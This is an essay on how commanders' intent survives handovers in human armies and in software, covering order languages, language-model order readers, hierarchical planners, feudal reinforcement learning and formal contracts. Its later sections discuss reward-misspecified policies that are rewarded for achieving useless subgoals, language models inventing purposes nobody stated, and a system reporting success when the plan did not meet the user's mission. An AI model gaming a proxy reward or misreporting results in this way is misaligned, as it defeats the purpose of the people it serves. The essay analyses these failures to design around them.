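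Coalitions face a similar problem because their members have learned different habits. Stewart quotes an experienced multinational commander who said that giving mission-type orders to people who do not understand them or are uneasy with them is likely to cause chaos. Coalitions therefore tend towards detailed orders. This can happen even when the officers are equally capable, because they may disagree about what an order leaves them free to do.

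High political risk gives a senior commander another reason to issue detailed orders. A platoon leader near a border may know the ground well but not know what his government has promised the neighbouring country, so a shot that makes sense to him could widen the war. The Army therefore lists legal and ethical ambiguity, the rules of engagement and the level of risk among the things that should affect how tightly a commander controls his subordinates.

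Sometimes, though, the subordinate is more cautious than the senior commander. In Kosovo in 1999, the American General Wesley Clark wanted the British General Michael Jackson to block the runway at Pristina airfield, where Russian troops had arrived first. Jackson refused because he thought it might start a fight with Russia. Clark later blamed their public dispute largely on different ideas of command, since a British field commander expected to be given a mission rather than continuing instructions. Close control protects against political danger only if the senior commander judges that danger better than his subordinate does.

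The name an army gives its approach is a poor guide to how it commands. Stewart cites the British field regulations of 1935, which a modern advocate of mission command could admire. Yet the British army that fought the Second World War was slow and cautious. Clark thought that American forces had always aspired to mission-type orders but seldom achieved them. The Army War College's War Room reports that students at the college identified peacetime bureaucracy as one obstacle. An officer who needs permission for routine matters in barracks gets little practice at making his own decisions.

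### Directing small units through live data

Drones and digital maps let commanders bypass the chain of command. A brigade commander can watch a platoon on a screen and tell its leader by radio what to do. Officers on both sides of the war in Ukraine have used live drone video to direct small attacks.

When a brigade commander talks directly to a platoon leader, one handover replaces three. The commander may also see an enemy vehicle that is hidden from the platoon, and he knows what the neighbouring units are doing. At Balaclava, Raglan had a better view than Lucan, and a picture they could both see would probably have made clear which guns he meant.

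But a commander can share a picture without using it to direct every unit. A battalion in the river-crossing example has 16 platoons. Suppose each needs a decision every ten minutes and each decision takes two minutes. A battalion commander who made them all would need 32 minutes for every ten-minute period. Four company commanders could manage, because each would need only eight. The battalion commander can direct one platoon through a critical moment, but he would be ignoring the other 15 meanwhile.

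More data can make this worse. Fontaine warns that modern sensors can produce more than an intelligence staff can process, and that people who do not know what their commander expects to happen may mistake an unexpected report for background noise. In the American and Singaporean experiment, the teams with basic tools did better, which also suggests that a better display does not necessarily produce better understanding. The equipment in that experiment is now old, however.

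Moltke made the main objection long before there were screens. He wrote that a commander who keeps intervening takes over work that belongs to others, destroys their effectiveness, and gives himself more tasks than he can perform. A company commander who has spent months passing on the brigade's instructions has had little practice at making decisions, and he will need that practice when the link fails. The argument is persuasive, but it rests on experience, not on a comparison of units with and without such intervention.

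### Which approach keeps the intent better?

How an army keeps the intent intact depends mostly on whether the plan will still fit the situation when the subordinate acts, and on how well he can choose a new method if it does not. The figures below are invented chances that his action serves the commander's intent, and they show how the two conditions interact.

| Kind of order | Plan still fits | Plan no longer fits |
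|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 95% | 10% |
| Mission-type, to an experienced subordinate | 85% | 50% |
| Mission-type, to an inexperienced subordinate | 70% | 20% |

With an experienced subordinate, the detailed order is the better choice only if the plan has more than an 80 percent chance of still fitting the situation, but with an inexperienced one, the threshold is about 29 percent. Training therefore improves the results of mission-type orders and also increases the number of situations in which a commander should use them.

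Jamming, long delays and an unpredictable enemy favour leaving the method to subordinates, because a correction may not arrive in time. Units need more instructions when they depend closely on one another's timing or come from armies with different habits. Orders need to state any political limit and the reason for it, because a subordinate cannot infer it from what he sees on the ground.

The balance can also change within a single operation. A division commander might set the time when each battalion drives onto the bridge, then let the battalions choose their own routes to the supply road once they are across. The U.S. Army makes a similar distinction between a helicopter landing, which needs precise timing, and the ground fighting that follows. Even during the tightly controlled part, it expects subordinates to use their initiative if their orders stop making sense. They can do so only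 if the order also gives the reason for the timetable.

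## Can intent be written in a form a machine can act on?

A battalion commander who reads "hold the bridge so that the division's tanks can cross by dawn" can work out what to do if the bridge falls. Older command software could only store and display that sentence. Hieb, Tolk and colleagues (2004) observed in *Extensible Battle Management Language (XBML)* that officers sent the most important information in an American command network, the commander's intent and orders, as free text in messages or separate files rather than as structured data.

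Free text works between people with the same training, although even they misread it. Hieb and colleagues thought the Army's vocabulary made free text harder for machines to interpret, because the terms had overlapping definitions and no clear rules for their use. Two officers who disagree about the meaning of "delay", as some of Shattuck's did, can at least discover the disagreement by talking, whereas a program that matches each word to a fixed routine cannot.

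The problem became urgent in training, where commanders wanted to direct simulated units from the equipment they would use in war. A simulated company cannot follow a paragraph of English unless somebody translates it into the simulation's own commands. Hieb and colleagues expected that orders to robots would need the same translation.

### Who, what, where, when and why

Battle management language is a formal language for orders and reports that software can read without ambiguity. It divides an order into fields for who, what, where, when and why, the same five elements a mission statement covers. Its developers showed a first prototype in 2002 and 2003, using an actual brigade order from the National Training Center.

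*Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages* (Tolk, Blais and colleagues, 2009) showed that five fields are too few. "Where" may be the place where a unit stands or the place where its action happens. In the river crossing, C Company fires from the near bank at enemy troops on the far bank, so a program given a single location could not determine which of the two it was. "Who" may be a named company or, while the staff is still planning, any company with tanks.

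How detailed the "what" in an order must be depends on who receives it. A unit that can plan for itself needs only the name of the task, as under mission command. For a machine that cannot plan, somebody must break the task into actions it can carry out directly. Tolk and colleagues wanted one language to handle both cases.

### A grammar for orders

Hieb and the German linguist Ulrich Schade wrote a grammar that sets out which fields an order needs and how they fit together. De Reus, de Krom and colleagues explain its design in *BML-enabling national C2 systems for coupling to Simulation*, using the order "advance to area Alpha as soon as possible". The grammar splits this into a task, a place and a time. Software can then connect "advance" to a movement routine and make area Alpha its destination. A simpler kind of grammar would work through the sentence word by word and produce intermediate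 pieces, such as "area Alpha as soon as possible", that a simulation couldn't use.

The basic rule for giving one task to one unit is:

`Order → Verb Tasker Taskee (Affected | Action) Where Start-When (End-When) Why Label (Mod)*`

The tasker gives the order and the taskee carries it out. "Affected" is whoever or whatever the task is directed at, such as the enemy in an attack, and "Action" is another unit's task that this task assists. The label is a unique name for the task. "Mod", short for modifier, describes how to do the task, and an order can have several modifiers or none. The end time is optional in the basic rule.

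The rule also varies by verb. "Advance" needs a route, while "ambush" needs a location and a target. "Rest" needs an end time, presumably because the unit might otherwise rest indefinitely.

The battalion's order to B Company could look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Verb | Block |
| Tasker | 2nd Battalion |
| Taskee | B Company |
| Affected | Enemy vehicles |
| Where | The roadblock site on the east road |
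| Start-When | No later than 0400 |
| End-When | (empty) |
| Why | To protect task BN-1, A Company's holding of the bridge |
| Label | BN-2 |
| Mod | (none) |

Filling in the form exposes a gap in the English order, which never stated how long the company should block the road. If the form had been used at Balaclava, Airey would have had to enter a location for the guns. The dispute over the full stop could not have arisen either, because each order names the unit that must carry it out.

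### What the "why" field can do

Because every task has a label, the reason for one task can point to another. B Company's task points to A Company's task, which is labeled BN-1. A Company's task can point to the brigade's order to the battalion, and that order can point to the division's order to the brigade. A program with access to all these orders can follow the labels upward and list every task whose chain does not reach the division's purpose. A staff officer performs the same nesting test by repeatedly asking why.

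When the bridge collapses, the program can also use the links to mark BN-1 as impossible and warn B Company's commander that BN-2 no longer has a purpose. But it cannot show him what to do next, because the nearest links all concern the bridge.

The program can recognise the ford as a substitute only if the "why" describes an end state, such as "the division's tanks are on the far bank by 0600". It can then compare any proposed crossing with that description. Planning algorithms search for actions that lead to a goal in this form. A "why" that links to another task is easier to enter and keeps the units coordinated, but it works only if that task stays worth doing.

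With either kind of link, the software will accept a plausible but wrong purpose as readily as a staff officer who checks only the format would.

### What the fields leave out

Suppose enemy tanks approach on the east road while trucks head for the ford, and B Company can stop only one group. The company may have a task and a reason for each, but the basic rule has no field for which reason matters more. A commander can partly express acceptable risk, because the possible modifiers de Reus and colleagues mention include carrying out a task cautiously and without avoidable risks. But the phrase changes nothing unless the receiving program has a cautious way of blocking a road and somebody has decided beforehand which risks it will treat as avoidable.

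Tolk and colleagues argue that machines need prohibitions stated as explicit, separate tasks, which they call negative tasks. Their example is "do not cross phase line alpha", a phase line being a line on the map that commanders use to control movement. At Safwan, a required field for prohibitions would at least have shown that the ban on offensive operations had been left out.

The receiving program already contains much of what a commander leaves unsaid. Armies use free text for their doctrine and their rules of engagement, which govern when soldiers may use force. Programmers build their own version of these into a simulation as fixed responses to events, such as returning fire when fired upon. Tolk and colleagues warn that the sending system cannot assume that the receiving system follows the same rules. They propose sending the order with a decision matrix, a table that gives the required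 response to each event during each activity. For example, if a battery is answering one call for artillery fire when another arrives, the table can require it to check which has priority. This would make some implicit intent explicit, but only for events the table's writers had foreseen.

### Attempts to formalise intent itself

Hieb and Schade (2007), in *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar*, extended the grammar from tasks to intent. They argued that a language with linguistic rules could express a commander's goals and concept of operations, which computers exchanging entries in a shared database could not do well enough. They drew on lexical functional grammar, a theory linguists use for ordinary languages, and its principles of completeness and coherence. A sentence is complete if it has everything its verb requires, so "block" without a place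 is incomplete. It is coherent if it has nothing the verb does not allow, so "rest" with a target is incoherent. Software can apply both tests, but an order that passes them can still have the wrong aim.

*The Operations Intent and Effects Model*, by Gustavsson and Hieb, takes a second approach and places intent in a chain of causes. In Gustavsson's 2009 slides, *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML*, a decision maker perceives an initial state and produces an order. The order describes actions, which cause effects, which produce an end state. In the river crossing, the order is to seize the bridge, the effect is that the enemy can no longer fire on it, and the end state is a division on the far bank.

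Separating these steps helps locate a failure. A Company may carry out its action perfectly without producing the effect, if enemy artillery can still reach the bridge from a hill nobody noticed. Or it may produce the effect without the end state, as when the bridge collapses. Both would count as successes in a language that contains only tasks. *Operations Intent and Effects Model and Formalism* (Gustavsson, Hieb and colleagues, 2009) offered the model to the people drafting the international standards.

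The model still needs effects and end states that a machine can recognise. Tolk and colleagues give the example of having sufficient supplies for an attack. An officer judges this without writing down a formula, but a program needs it broken down into enough fuel and enough ammunition. The fuel needed depends on the terrain and weather, and the ammunition needed depends on the enemy and on how well trained one's own soldiers are.

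They also separate aims that a unit must achieve from situations it must avoid. People hardly notice the difference, but it matters to a program. Once "The tanks are across" becomes true, the program can stop checking it. "The enemy cannot reach the bridge" has to stay true until somebody says it no longer matters, and B Company's order leaves the end time empty.

### The NATO trials

*Battle Management Language* (de Reus, de Krom and colleagues, 2008) reports that NATO set up a group in 2006 to test the language. The group held its first demonstration the following year at a simulation conference in Orlando. In the scenario, a multinational brigade had to secure an airport with two of its three battalion-sized task forces. The brigade commander had already chosen the American task force and had to pick either the Dutch or the Norwegian one as the second. Each had a plan for the same mission,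 and simulations were to help him compare the two plans.

Three national command systems sent plans to three simulations. De Reus and colleagues report that the partners connected them in a few months and that the plans, which military staff had written, needed only minor changes to fit the language. Several things caused trouble:

- Plans contained standby tasks, such as being prepared to support another unit when ordered.
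- Units could move from one commander to another during the operation.
- Lines that controlled artillery fire could come into force and lapse again.
- The systems could not start one task when another had finished.

The first of these bears most directly on intent, because a commander uses standby tasks and reserves to leave a decision open. In the river crossing, D Company's only task is to wait until it is clear where the battalion needs it. De Reus and colleagues thought the underlying data model could represent most of these features fairly well. But starting one task when another ended also required the simulation to report that the first was finished. The group planned to add such reports in its next phase.

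The trial is good evidence that software can exchange tasks between countries. It did not test whether intent is preserved, because it aimed only to direct simulated units, which did not require the grammar's rules for intent. The Dutch command system held each plan as a five-paragraph document, a list of units and a map overlay. The developers took the tasks from the overlay and ignored the document, where the written intent belongs, because software could not reliably extract its contents. A commander then chose which unit would do each task.

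The simulations also limited what a commander could order, because they could perform only some of the tasks in the language and each followed its own country's doctrine. A French and a Spanish simulation both received the Dutch plan, so the same formal order went to two programs that followed different doctrines.

### C2SIM

The current standard is C2SIM (Command and Control Systems to Simulation Systems Interoperation), from the Simulation Interoperability Standards Organization. Its core document is SISO-STD-019-2020. According to *C2SIM in nutshell*, a guide from the Dutch research organisation TNO, the aim is to let countries in a coalition exchange orders while each keeps its own command and simulation systems. The standard specifies what information the systems must exchange, but not how they transmit it or how programmers build them.

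At a NATO interoperability exercise in 2019, the US Army's Redstone Test Center tested a draft of the C2Sim standard by connecting command equipment to OneSAF, an Army simulation. *Lessons Learned Implementing the C2Sim Standard* reports that military role-players could control simulated units directly, with less need for operators in between. But the units' behaviour was very limited. OneSAF needed many inputs that the draft messages had no fields for, so the engineers fixed those values in the program, where the commander could not change them. The report recommends adding more fields.

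The test used one simulation and a draft of the standard, so it did not evaluate the published version. It does show that when a formal order omits something, the machine carrying it out fills the gap. If the order to B Company has no field for when to open fire, the simulated company will still open fire at some distance, which an engineer may have chosen months earlier for a different exercise.

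### Language models that read ordinary orders

A language model can work with the English order directly, so the commander does not have to fit his intent into fields. In *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System*, Park, Shim and Kim (2026) propose a system for the South Korean military that would do this as the first step of planning. They work at the country's defence ministry, its defence research agency and Inha University.

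Their design follows the staff procedure. A language model reads the operation order, picks out the specified tasks, the purpose, and the intents of the commanders one and two levels up, and proposes implied tasks. Other programs combine images, reports and terrain data into a picture of the enemy. They also generate possible courses of action, play them out against the enemy's likely moves, and recommend one to the commander with reasons.

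Park and colleagues regard mission analysis as the step that demands the most precision, because a mistake there leads to flawed plans in every later step. They illustrate it with this example:

| Item | Content |
|---|---|
| Specified task | Secure an objective area. |
| Purpose | Ensure that follow-on forces can manoeuvre. |
| Implied task | Secure the route to the objective. |
| Constraint | A river runs from east to west. |
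| End state | The enemy in the area of operations is neutralised. |
| Mission | Secure the objective and ensure that follow-on forces can manoeuvre. |

The example is only an illustration, but its last line changes the meaning slightly. The unit was to secure the objective *so that* others could manoeuvre. The mission joins the two with "and", which turns the purpose into a second task. A commander who finds the objective useless could read the original as permission to help the follow-on forces some other way, within his limits. Under the new version, he must do both. The end state also requires more than the purpose does, since follow-on forces may be able to pass even if some enemy units in the area have not been neutralised.

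The design also uses the language model both to extract what the order states and to infer implied tasks. Specified tasks and the higher commanders' intents are in the order, usually in known paragraphs, so an officer can check the model's answer against the text. He cannot check implied tasks that way because the order doesn't state them. The battalion's staff saw from a map that the east road had to be blocked. A model with only the order would have had no reason to mention the road, so the design adds live information about the ground and the enemy.

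Park and colleagues only propose an architecture, so their paper cannot show how often such a model would be right. An accuracy test would have to score missed tasks, invented tasks and purposes separately, because a single percentage could hide a serious error among many trivial successes. Even if software read the purpose correctly in 99 orders out of 100, it would misread the purpose in about 14 of the division's 1,364 orders. If one of those were a brigade's order, the error could reach a quarter of the division.

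### Missing intent and invented intent

A formal language tends to lose whatever it has no field for, while a language model may add something that nobody said. In the earlier example, a regiment must seize an airport but has not been told why. Under Hieb and Schade's basic rule, the order is incomplete, and an editor that enforces the rule would prompt for a reason before sending it. A language model filling in a summary might write "in order to land reinforcements", because armies often seize airports for that purpose. If the general only wanted to deny the airfield to the enemy, the regiment might then take heavy losses to keep the runway intact, even though destroying it would have suited him.

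| What is in the order | Likely error with a formal language | Likely error with a language model |
|---|---|---|
| No purpose | The sender enters something vague to satisfy the form. | The model supplies a common purpose. |
| An unclear reference, such as "the guns" | The sender enters a precise but wrong location. | The model picks one meaning and does not mention the other. |
| A limit in unusual words | The limit has no field and drops out. | The model softens it or turns it into a familiar rule. |
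| An unstated but necessary task | The receiving unit gets no such task. | The model infers the wrong task, or one beyond the unit's authority. |

An omission is usually easier to find than an invented purpose. Engineers can list the fields a formal language lacks before anybody uses it, and they can look up a simulation's default values, but a purpose that a language model invented reads just like one the commander wrote. Passing intent repeatedly from one model to another raises further problems.

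Separating what the language model has read from what it has inferred would be better than banning inference, which would remove the invented purposes but also the implied tasks that make the model useful. The model could fill in the formal fields, attach the sentence in the order that supports each entry, and mark any entry without one as its own suggestion. For the battalion in the river crossing, "so that the division's tanks can cross by dawn" would appear beside the supporting sentence from the brigade's order. "Block the east road" would appear as a suggestion, with the map and the enemy's twenty-minute drive as the reason, and the battalion commander would decide whether to order it.

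## How do algorithms divide a goal among subordinates?

Once a headquarters has understood its order, it must write new ones for the units below. Researchers began automating this step decades before language models could read an order in English. The three main approaches divide a goal using stored recipes, learning from reward, or formal contracts. Any of them could divide the river crossing among brigades, battalions and companies, but each keeps a different part of the commander's purpose.

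### Stored recipes

In hierarchical task network planning, a program called a planner breaks tasks down using methods that people have written in advance. A method consists of the task it is for, the conditions under which the planner may use it, and the subtasks that replace the task. For the river crossing, the library of methods might include these:

| Task | Condition | Subtasks |
|---|---|---|
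| Get the tanks across | A bridge is standing. | Seize the bridge. Keep the enemy away from it. Drive across. |
| Get the tanks across | Tanks can use a ford. | Secure the ford. Keep the enemy away from it. Drive across. |
| Keep the enemy away from the bridge | One road leads to it. | Send a company to the road. Block the road. |

If the bridge is standing, the planner can use the first method. It then looks for a method for each subtask and continues until every remaining task is one a unit can carry out directly, such as driving to the mill. According to *Timeline-based Planning and Execution with Uncertainty* (2019), these methods encode standard operating procedures, so a library of them serves a planner much as doctrine serves a staff.

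The library need not contain the reason for the crossing. In classical planning, the user describes a desired situation, and the program searches for actions that produce it. A task network planner instead starts from a task and, as *Hierarchical Planning in the IPC* (2019) explains, accepts any sequence of actions that units can execute and that the methods can produce from that task. *HyperTensioN and Total-order Forward Decomposition optimizations* (2022) compares this to baking a cake from a recipe, where following the steps achieves the goal without anybody stating it.

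"Get the tanks across" is therefore only a label. If a programmer forgot the subtask "drive across", the planner would produce a plan for seizing and guarding the bridge and mark the task as solved. The programmer can prevent this by adding a final task that is possible only when the tanks are on the far bank, but that requires specifying the end state.

### When the details do not fit the plan

Planning in outline first saves time if the planner can always fill in the details afterwards. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) named this condition. A hierarchy has the property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, every outline solution can be completed in detail without changing the outline. A division could then settle its plan and pass it on, and no battalion would have to send its part back as impossible. *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*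 (2024) proves a similar result for one logical language. The program can work out each step of the outline separately if the outline is a sound abstraction of the detailed model and the program has complete information at the detailed level.

Suppose the division's model of the river includes bridges and fords but no weight limits, so crossing by the bridge is a valid plan. In the battalion's model, which includes weights, the bridge carries 20 tonnes and a tank weighs 60, so no choice of route or company will make the plan work. The planner has to backtrack, which means returning to the level where it chose the bridge, choosing the ford instead, and replanning everything below that level. If none of the models includes weights, the planner can't detect the problem, and the bridge will collapse under the tanks.

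In *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, Bacchus and Yang called the property a strong requirement that practical problems do not often meet. They also modeled how much a planner must search when an outline can be completed only with a certain probability. The amount of search depends greatly on when the planner discovers a bad choice. Suppose one choice in four works at each of five levels. If the planner discovers each bad choice immediately, it needs about four attempts per level, or 20 in all. If it discovers them only in the finished plan and starts again from the top each time, it needs about 4⁵, or 1,024. For the same reason, an engineer on the brigade's staff who knows the weight limits can save the battalion a lot of useless planning.

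The situation can also change while units carry out the plan. To handle this, Rizzo, Muñoz-Avila and Aha (2026), in *Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle*, give each goal one condition for judging that it has succeeded and another for judging that it has become unachievable. In one of their simulations, a boat rescues tsunami survivors, and waves can knock people overboard. If fewer people arrive at the base than the program recorded as on board, it creates a new goal to search the last area again.

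With the same two conditions, a planner for the river crossing could drop the task of holding the bridge as soon as the bridge fell. It would switch to the ford only if someone had written a method for fords. When Rizzo and colleagues' program finds no method that fits, the boat stays idle until the situation changes. They suggest adding their earlier system, ChatHTN, which asks ChatGPT how to divide the task when the library has no method. The boat would then have a task, but nobody would have checked the method beforehand.

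### Learning to obey

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulation, receives a numerical reward, and gradually learns to choose the actions that earn more, so it does not need a library of methods. The result is a policy, a rule that picks an action for each situation. In the hierarchical version, a high-level policy sets subgoals, and lower-level policies learn to achieve them.

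Much of this work builds on a 1993 proposal by Dayan and Hinton, in *Feudal Reinforcement Learning*. They called the policies managers and sub-managers, although each was only a table of numbers, and gave the system two rules:

- **Reward hiding.** A manager rewards a sub-manager for achieving the subgoal it was set, whether or not this helps with the manager's own goal.
- **Information hiding.** A sub-manager does not receive the goal that its manager was set from above, and the higher level does not learn how the manager divided the work.

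Dayan and Hinton tested the scheme on a maze of 32 by 32 squares, divided into quarters, then quarters of quarters, with a manager for each area. A manager could order a move north, south, east or west, or a search of the current area. At first the system was slower than ordinary reinforcement learning, because many low-level moves did not carry out the orders from above. Later it learned much faster how to reach the goal, and the pattern was similar after they moved the goal. They advised caution in reading the results because they had made little effort to tune either system.

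A survey, *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), describes feudal systems as telling the level below what to achieve and leaving open how. That resembles mission command, but information hiding is the opposite of the two-levels-up rule. In a feudal system, the battalion-level policy would receive only "hold the bridge", and its reward would depend on nothing else:

| What the battalion does | Reward for the battalion-level policy | Do the tanks cross? |
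|---|---|---|
| Seizes and holds a bridge too weak for tanks | Full | No |
| Leaves the bridge and secures the ford | None | Yes |

In the maze, a manager did not even learn from the second kind of result, because the program updated its estimates only when all the levels below had done what they were told.

Dayan and Hinton had good reasons for both rules. Early in training, the managers' orders are mostly bad, but reward hiding lets the lower levels become competent anyway. A brigade-level policy that keeps choosing weak bridges earns little reward, and over thousands of simulated crossings it can learn to choose fords. A real division can't learn this way because it crosses the river only once.

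Information hiding keeps the learning problem small. If a sub-manager has to distinguish 100 situations and can receive five different orders, it has 500 cases to learn. If it also has to consider the five orders its manager might have received, it has 2,500, and each further level multiplies the number by five. Dayan and Hinton acknowledged that a sub-manager that knew the higher goal could sometimes do better by bypassing its manager. An officer can learn the higher goal with only a little extra reading.

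### Tying the reward to the level above

Later researchers have tried to link the rewards more closely to the overall goal. Marzi, Alippi and Cini (2025), in *Hierarchical Message-Passing Policies for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, base a subordinate's reward on how much better things turned out for its manager than the manager's policy had predicted. This quantity is the manager's advantage. In simplified form:

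`advantage = reward received + estimated value at the end − estimated value at the start`

Suppose the brigade-level policy starts with an estimate of 0.6 for getting the tanks across and receives no reward along the way. The advantage is −0.5 if the battalion takes the weak bridge and the estimate falls to 0.1, and +0.3 if it takes the ford and the estimate rises to 0.9. The battalion-level policy still isn't given the higher goal, but it is now penalized for holding a useless bridge.

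Marzi and colleagues prove that maximising these rewards at one level also maximises the reward for the overall task, provided the other levels stay fixed. For the lower levels, the proof also assumes that later rewards count almost as much as immediate ones and that subgoals do not last too long. In their experiments they trained all the levels at once, which the proof does not cover.

In one experiment, ten simulated agents gathered resources. An agent could consume a resource for its own reward or deliver it to a fixed place, which prolonged the game. In the hardest version, agents with only advantage-based rewards averaged a return of 1,168, compared with 375 for agents with only their own rewards from the game and 381 for agents with both. In a second task, where seven robots explored an area, the three arrangements scored between 117 and 121. Advantage-based rewards therefore helped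 most where an agent could profit at the group's expense.

The link is only as reliable as the manager's estimates. If the brigade-level policy has not learned that bridges have weight limits, its estimate will rise when the battalion seizes the weak bridge, and the battalion-level policy will receive a good reward for seizing it.

### Experiments in simulated combat

Black and Darken (2025), in *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach*, put managers trained by machine learning in charge of units that followed a fixed script. Black works at the U.S. Marine Corps Warfighting Lab and Darken at the Naval Postgraduate School. Their wargame had a board of 10 by 10 hexagons, six or nine units per side, and one or two cities. Each manager controlled three units and sent them to one of 49 areas. The units attacked any enemy in range on the way and fought by their script once they arrived.

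They trained five versions, each on its own set of ten scenarios, and played 100,000 games with each against a fully scripted opponent. For comparison, they did the same with scripted units that had no manager and with units that each learned to act for themselves.

| Side playing against the script | Average score | Lowest and highest of the five averages |
|---|---|---|
| Learned managers with scripted units | 490 | 13 to 692 |
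| Scripted units only | −1 | −117 to 263 |
| Individually learned units | −603 | −1,051 to −334 |

The average for the scripted units is probably a mistake, since the five results Black and Darken list average about 45. The managers did much better either way. But they played the same scenarios against the same opponent as in training, so the experiment does not show how they would handle an unfamiliar river. The comparison with individually learned units is also weak, because Black and Darken expected those units to do badly on a board this size.

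Two features of the design would matter at the river. Each scripted unit receives information only about its own area, so a crew watching the east road would receive none about the ford. A manager chooses a new area only when all its surviving units have reached the old one. If the bridge collapsed while one company was still on its way, the others would not receive a new task until it arrived.

Hösch, Sestini and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Control in Multi-Agent Games*, used a language model as the commander. In their game, two teams of two fight to occupy a zone, and the first team to hold it for a total of eight seconds wins. About twice a second, the language model assigned each player on its team one of four learned skills: moving to the zone, fighting, defending the zone, or retreating. Hösch and colleagues compared this team with one that followed hand-written rules and one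 whose players had learned the whole game without a commander. Each pair of teams played 1,000 games.

The language model's team won 46.4 percent of its games against the team with hand-written rules and lost 51.5 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Both teams easily beat the players without a commander, who won 17 to 19 percent of their games. Yet those players had by far the best combat record, with about two kills per death, while the team with hand-written rules won the most games with 0.4 kills per death. This shows that a good combat score can accompany a poor win rate, so a manager that rewarded its subordinates for kills would have encouraged the wrong thing. The result does not test reward hiding, because the players without a commander were not subordinates in a hierarchy.

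Even at the top of such a hierarchy, the purpose has to be expressed as a number. In *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the commander policy's reward consists only of points for kills and a fixed penalty. In Black and Darken's scenarios with one city, holding the city earns 24 points in each phase of the game, and each point of damage to the enemy earns one. A manager will therefore accept up to 24 points of damage to its own side to hold the city for another phase. Whoever programs the reward has to decide how much damage the city is worth, whereas a general can write "cut the supply road" without specifying how many soldiers the road is worth.

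### Formal contracts

Engineers who need more certainty than trial and error can give them sometimes write a contract for each part of a system. It states what the part assumes about everything around it, and what it guarantees as long as the assumption holds. For the battalion's attack, two of the contracts might be:

| Unit | Assumes | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| A Company | No enemy tanks reach the bridge from the east. | It takes the bridge by 0330 and holds it. |
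| B Company | It can drive over the bridge from 0330, and meets no more than ten enemy tanks. | From 0400, no enemy vehicle reaches the bridge by the east road. |

Let *A* be what the battalion as a whole assumes and *G* what it must guarantee, with *A₁*, *G₁* and so on for the companies. The division of work is sound if two conditions hold:

`A and G₁ and G₂ and … and Gₙ together imply G`

`A and the guarantees of the other units imply Aᵢ, for every unit i`

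The first condition means that if every company keeps its promise, the battalion keeps its own. The second means that somebody provides whatever each company relies on. The two contracts above fail the second condition. A Company needs protection to the east from 0330, but B Company provides it only from 0400, and enemy tanks can reach the bridge in twenty minutes. The plan looked reasonable because "block the east road by 0400" and "seize the bridge by 0330" are each sensible on their own. The battalion commander could close the gap by giving A Company anti-tank weapons for the first half-hour and changing its assumption to match.

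The companies also depend on each other, which can make such a proof circular. If each waited for the other to act first, both could keep their contracts and nothing would happen. The times prevent this here because A Company takes the bridge without B Company's help, B Company then crosses it, and A Company relies on the roadblock only after that.

A chain of command can apply the same conditions at every handover. If the guarantees of each unit's subordinates imply the unit's own, then the crews' guarantees imply the division's, and nothing in the stated goal is lost, however many levels there are. In Williamson's model, by contrast, every handover loses something.

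But the proof covers only the stated goal. If *G* is "the bridge is in friendly hands", A Company's guarantee is enough, even if the bridge cannot carry the tanks. If *G* is "60-tonne tanks are on the far bank by 0600", the proof fails unless somebody guarantees that the bridge can carry them. The contracts also permit everything they do not forbid. If the brigade commander expects his troops to spare the village beside the bridge but nobody has written this down, a plan that destroys the village can satisfy every contract.

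A contract also stops binding a unit when the assumption behind it fails. If B Company meets twenty tanks instead of the assumed ten, it can withdraw without firing and still have kept its contract. A human company commander would know to at least delay the tanks and warn A Company. A machine needs another contract for that case and a way to detect that the first no longer applies.

### What happens to each approach at the river

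The three approaches offer different guarantees, and the collapse of the bridge puts them all outside the situation they started from.

| Approach | What it guarantees | What must be true | When the bridge collapses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task networks | The plan follows the stored methods, and units can execute each action in turn. | The methods lead to the purpose, and the model of each action is correct. | The planner uses its method for fords. If it has none, it has no plan. |
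| Feudal learning | Usually nothing firm. With enough training, lower levels tend to achieve their subgoals. | The operation resembles the training. | The battalion-level policy pursues the bridge until it receives another subgoal. If the policies never trained on fords, their choices are unpredictable. |
| Contracts | The whole achieves its stated goal. | Every assumption holds, and every unit keeps its guarantee. | The proof no longer applies, and the contracts do not contain a new plan. |

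A designer can combine task networks and contracts, for example by using a network to generate a plan and contracts to check it. Somebody still has to translate the commander's English into methods or formulas first.

### From an English mission to a checked plan

Dai, Wang and colleagues at Nanjing University use a language model for this translation in *From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026). They distinguish two gaps between a mission and its execution. The semantic gap is the difference between what the user asked for and what the formal plan requires, as when the plan is to take the wrong bridge. The feasibility gap is the difference between what the plan requires and what the machines can do, as when the plan sends tanks over a bridge too weak to hold them.

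Their system works in four steps:

1. The language model writes a task tree, which shows which tasks run in sequence and which in parallel. It also writes the mission's requirements as formulas in signal temporal logic, a notation for what must be true and when.
2. A checking program looks for contradictions between the tree and the formulas, and the language model corrects any that it finds.
3. The language model specifies what each machine must do, and a control program searches for movements that satisfy all the requirements.
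4. If the search fails, the control program reports which requirement failed and during which tasks, and the language model revises the tree.

In this notation, a diamond means "at some time" and a square means "always". When the bridge collapses at 0430, the division's deadline and the battalion's boundary could read:

`◇[0,90] tanks_across`

`□ not south_of_boundary`

The first formula means that the tanks must be across within the next 90 minutes, and the second means that the battalion must never go south of its boundary. Unlike the "why" field of a formal order language, these formulas can express deadlines and prohibitions in a form that software can test against a simulated movement.

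Dai and colleagues give the example of two trucks that must drive to their destinations in parallel within 20 seconds, staying at least a metre apart, before a robotic arm unloads them. The language model's first plan started the unloading at the same time as the driving. A checker caught the contradiction because one of the model's own formulas required the first truck to arrive before the arm began. The corrected plan made the trucks collide where their routes crossed. The third sent a truck on a detour of about 37 metres, too far to cover in time at one metre a second. The fourth gave each truck a 20-metre route and kept them apart.

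Dai and colleagues prove that any contradiction the checker reports is real. The checker cannot settle questions about distance or elapsed time, which it leaves to the control program. It also cannot compare the formulas with what the user meant. The same language model writes both the tree and the formulas, so it can misread the mission the same way in both, and the two will agree even though both are wrong.

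The main test used seven simulated settings, including a household and an earthquake rescue, with four missions in each and five attempts at each mission. With GPT-5 as the language model, the system produced executable movements in 91.4 percent of the 140 attempts. Scripts and human inspection confirmed that 87.9 percent of all attempts also satisfied the original mission. In the other five executable attempts, the control program reported success, but the plan did not do what the user had asked.

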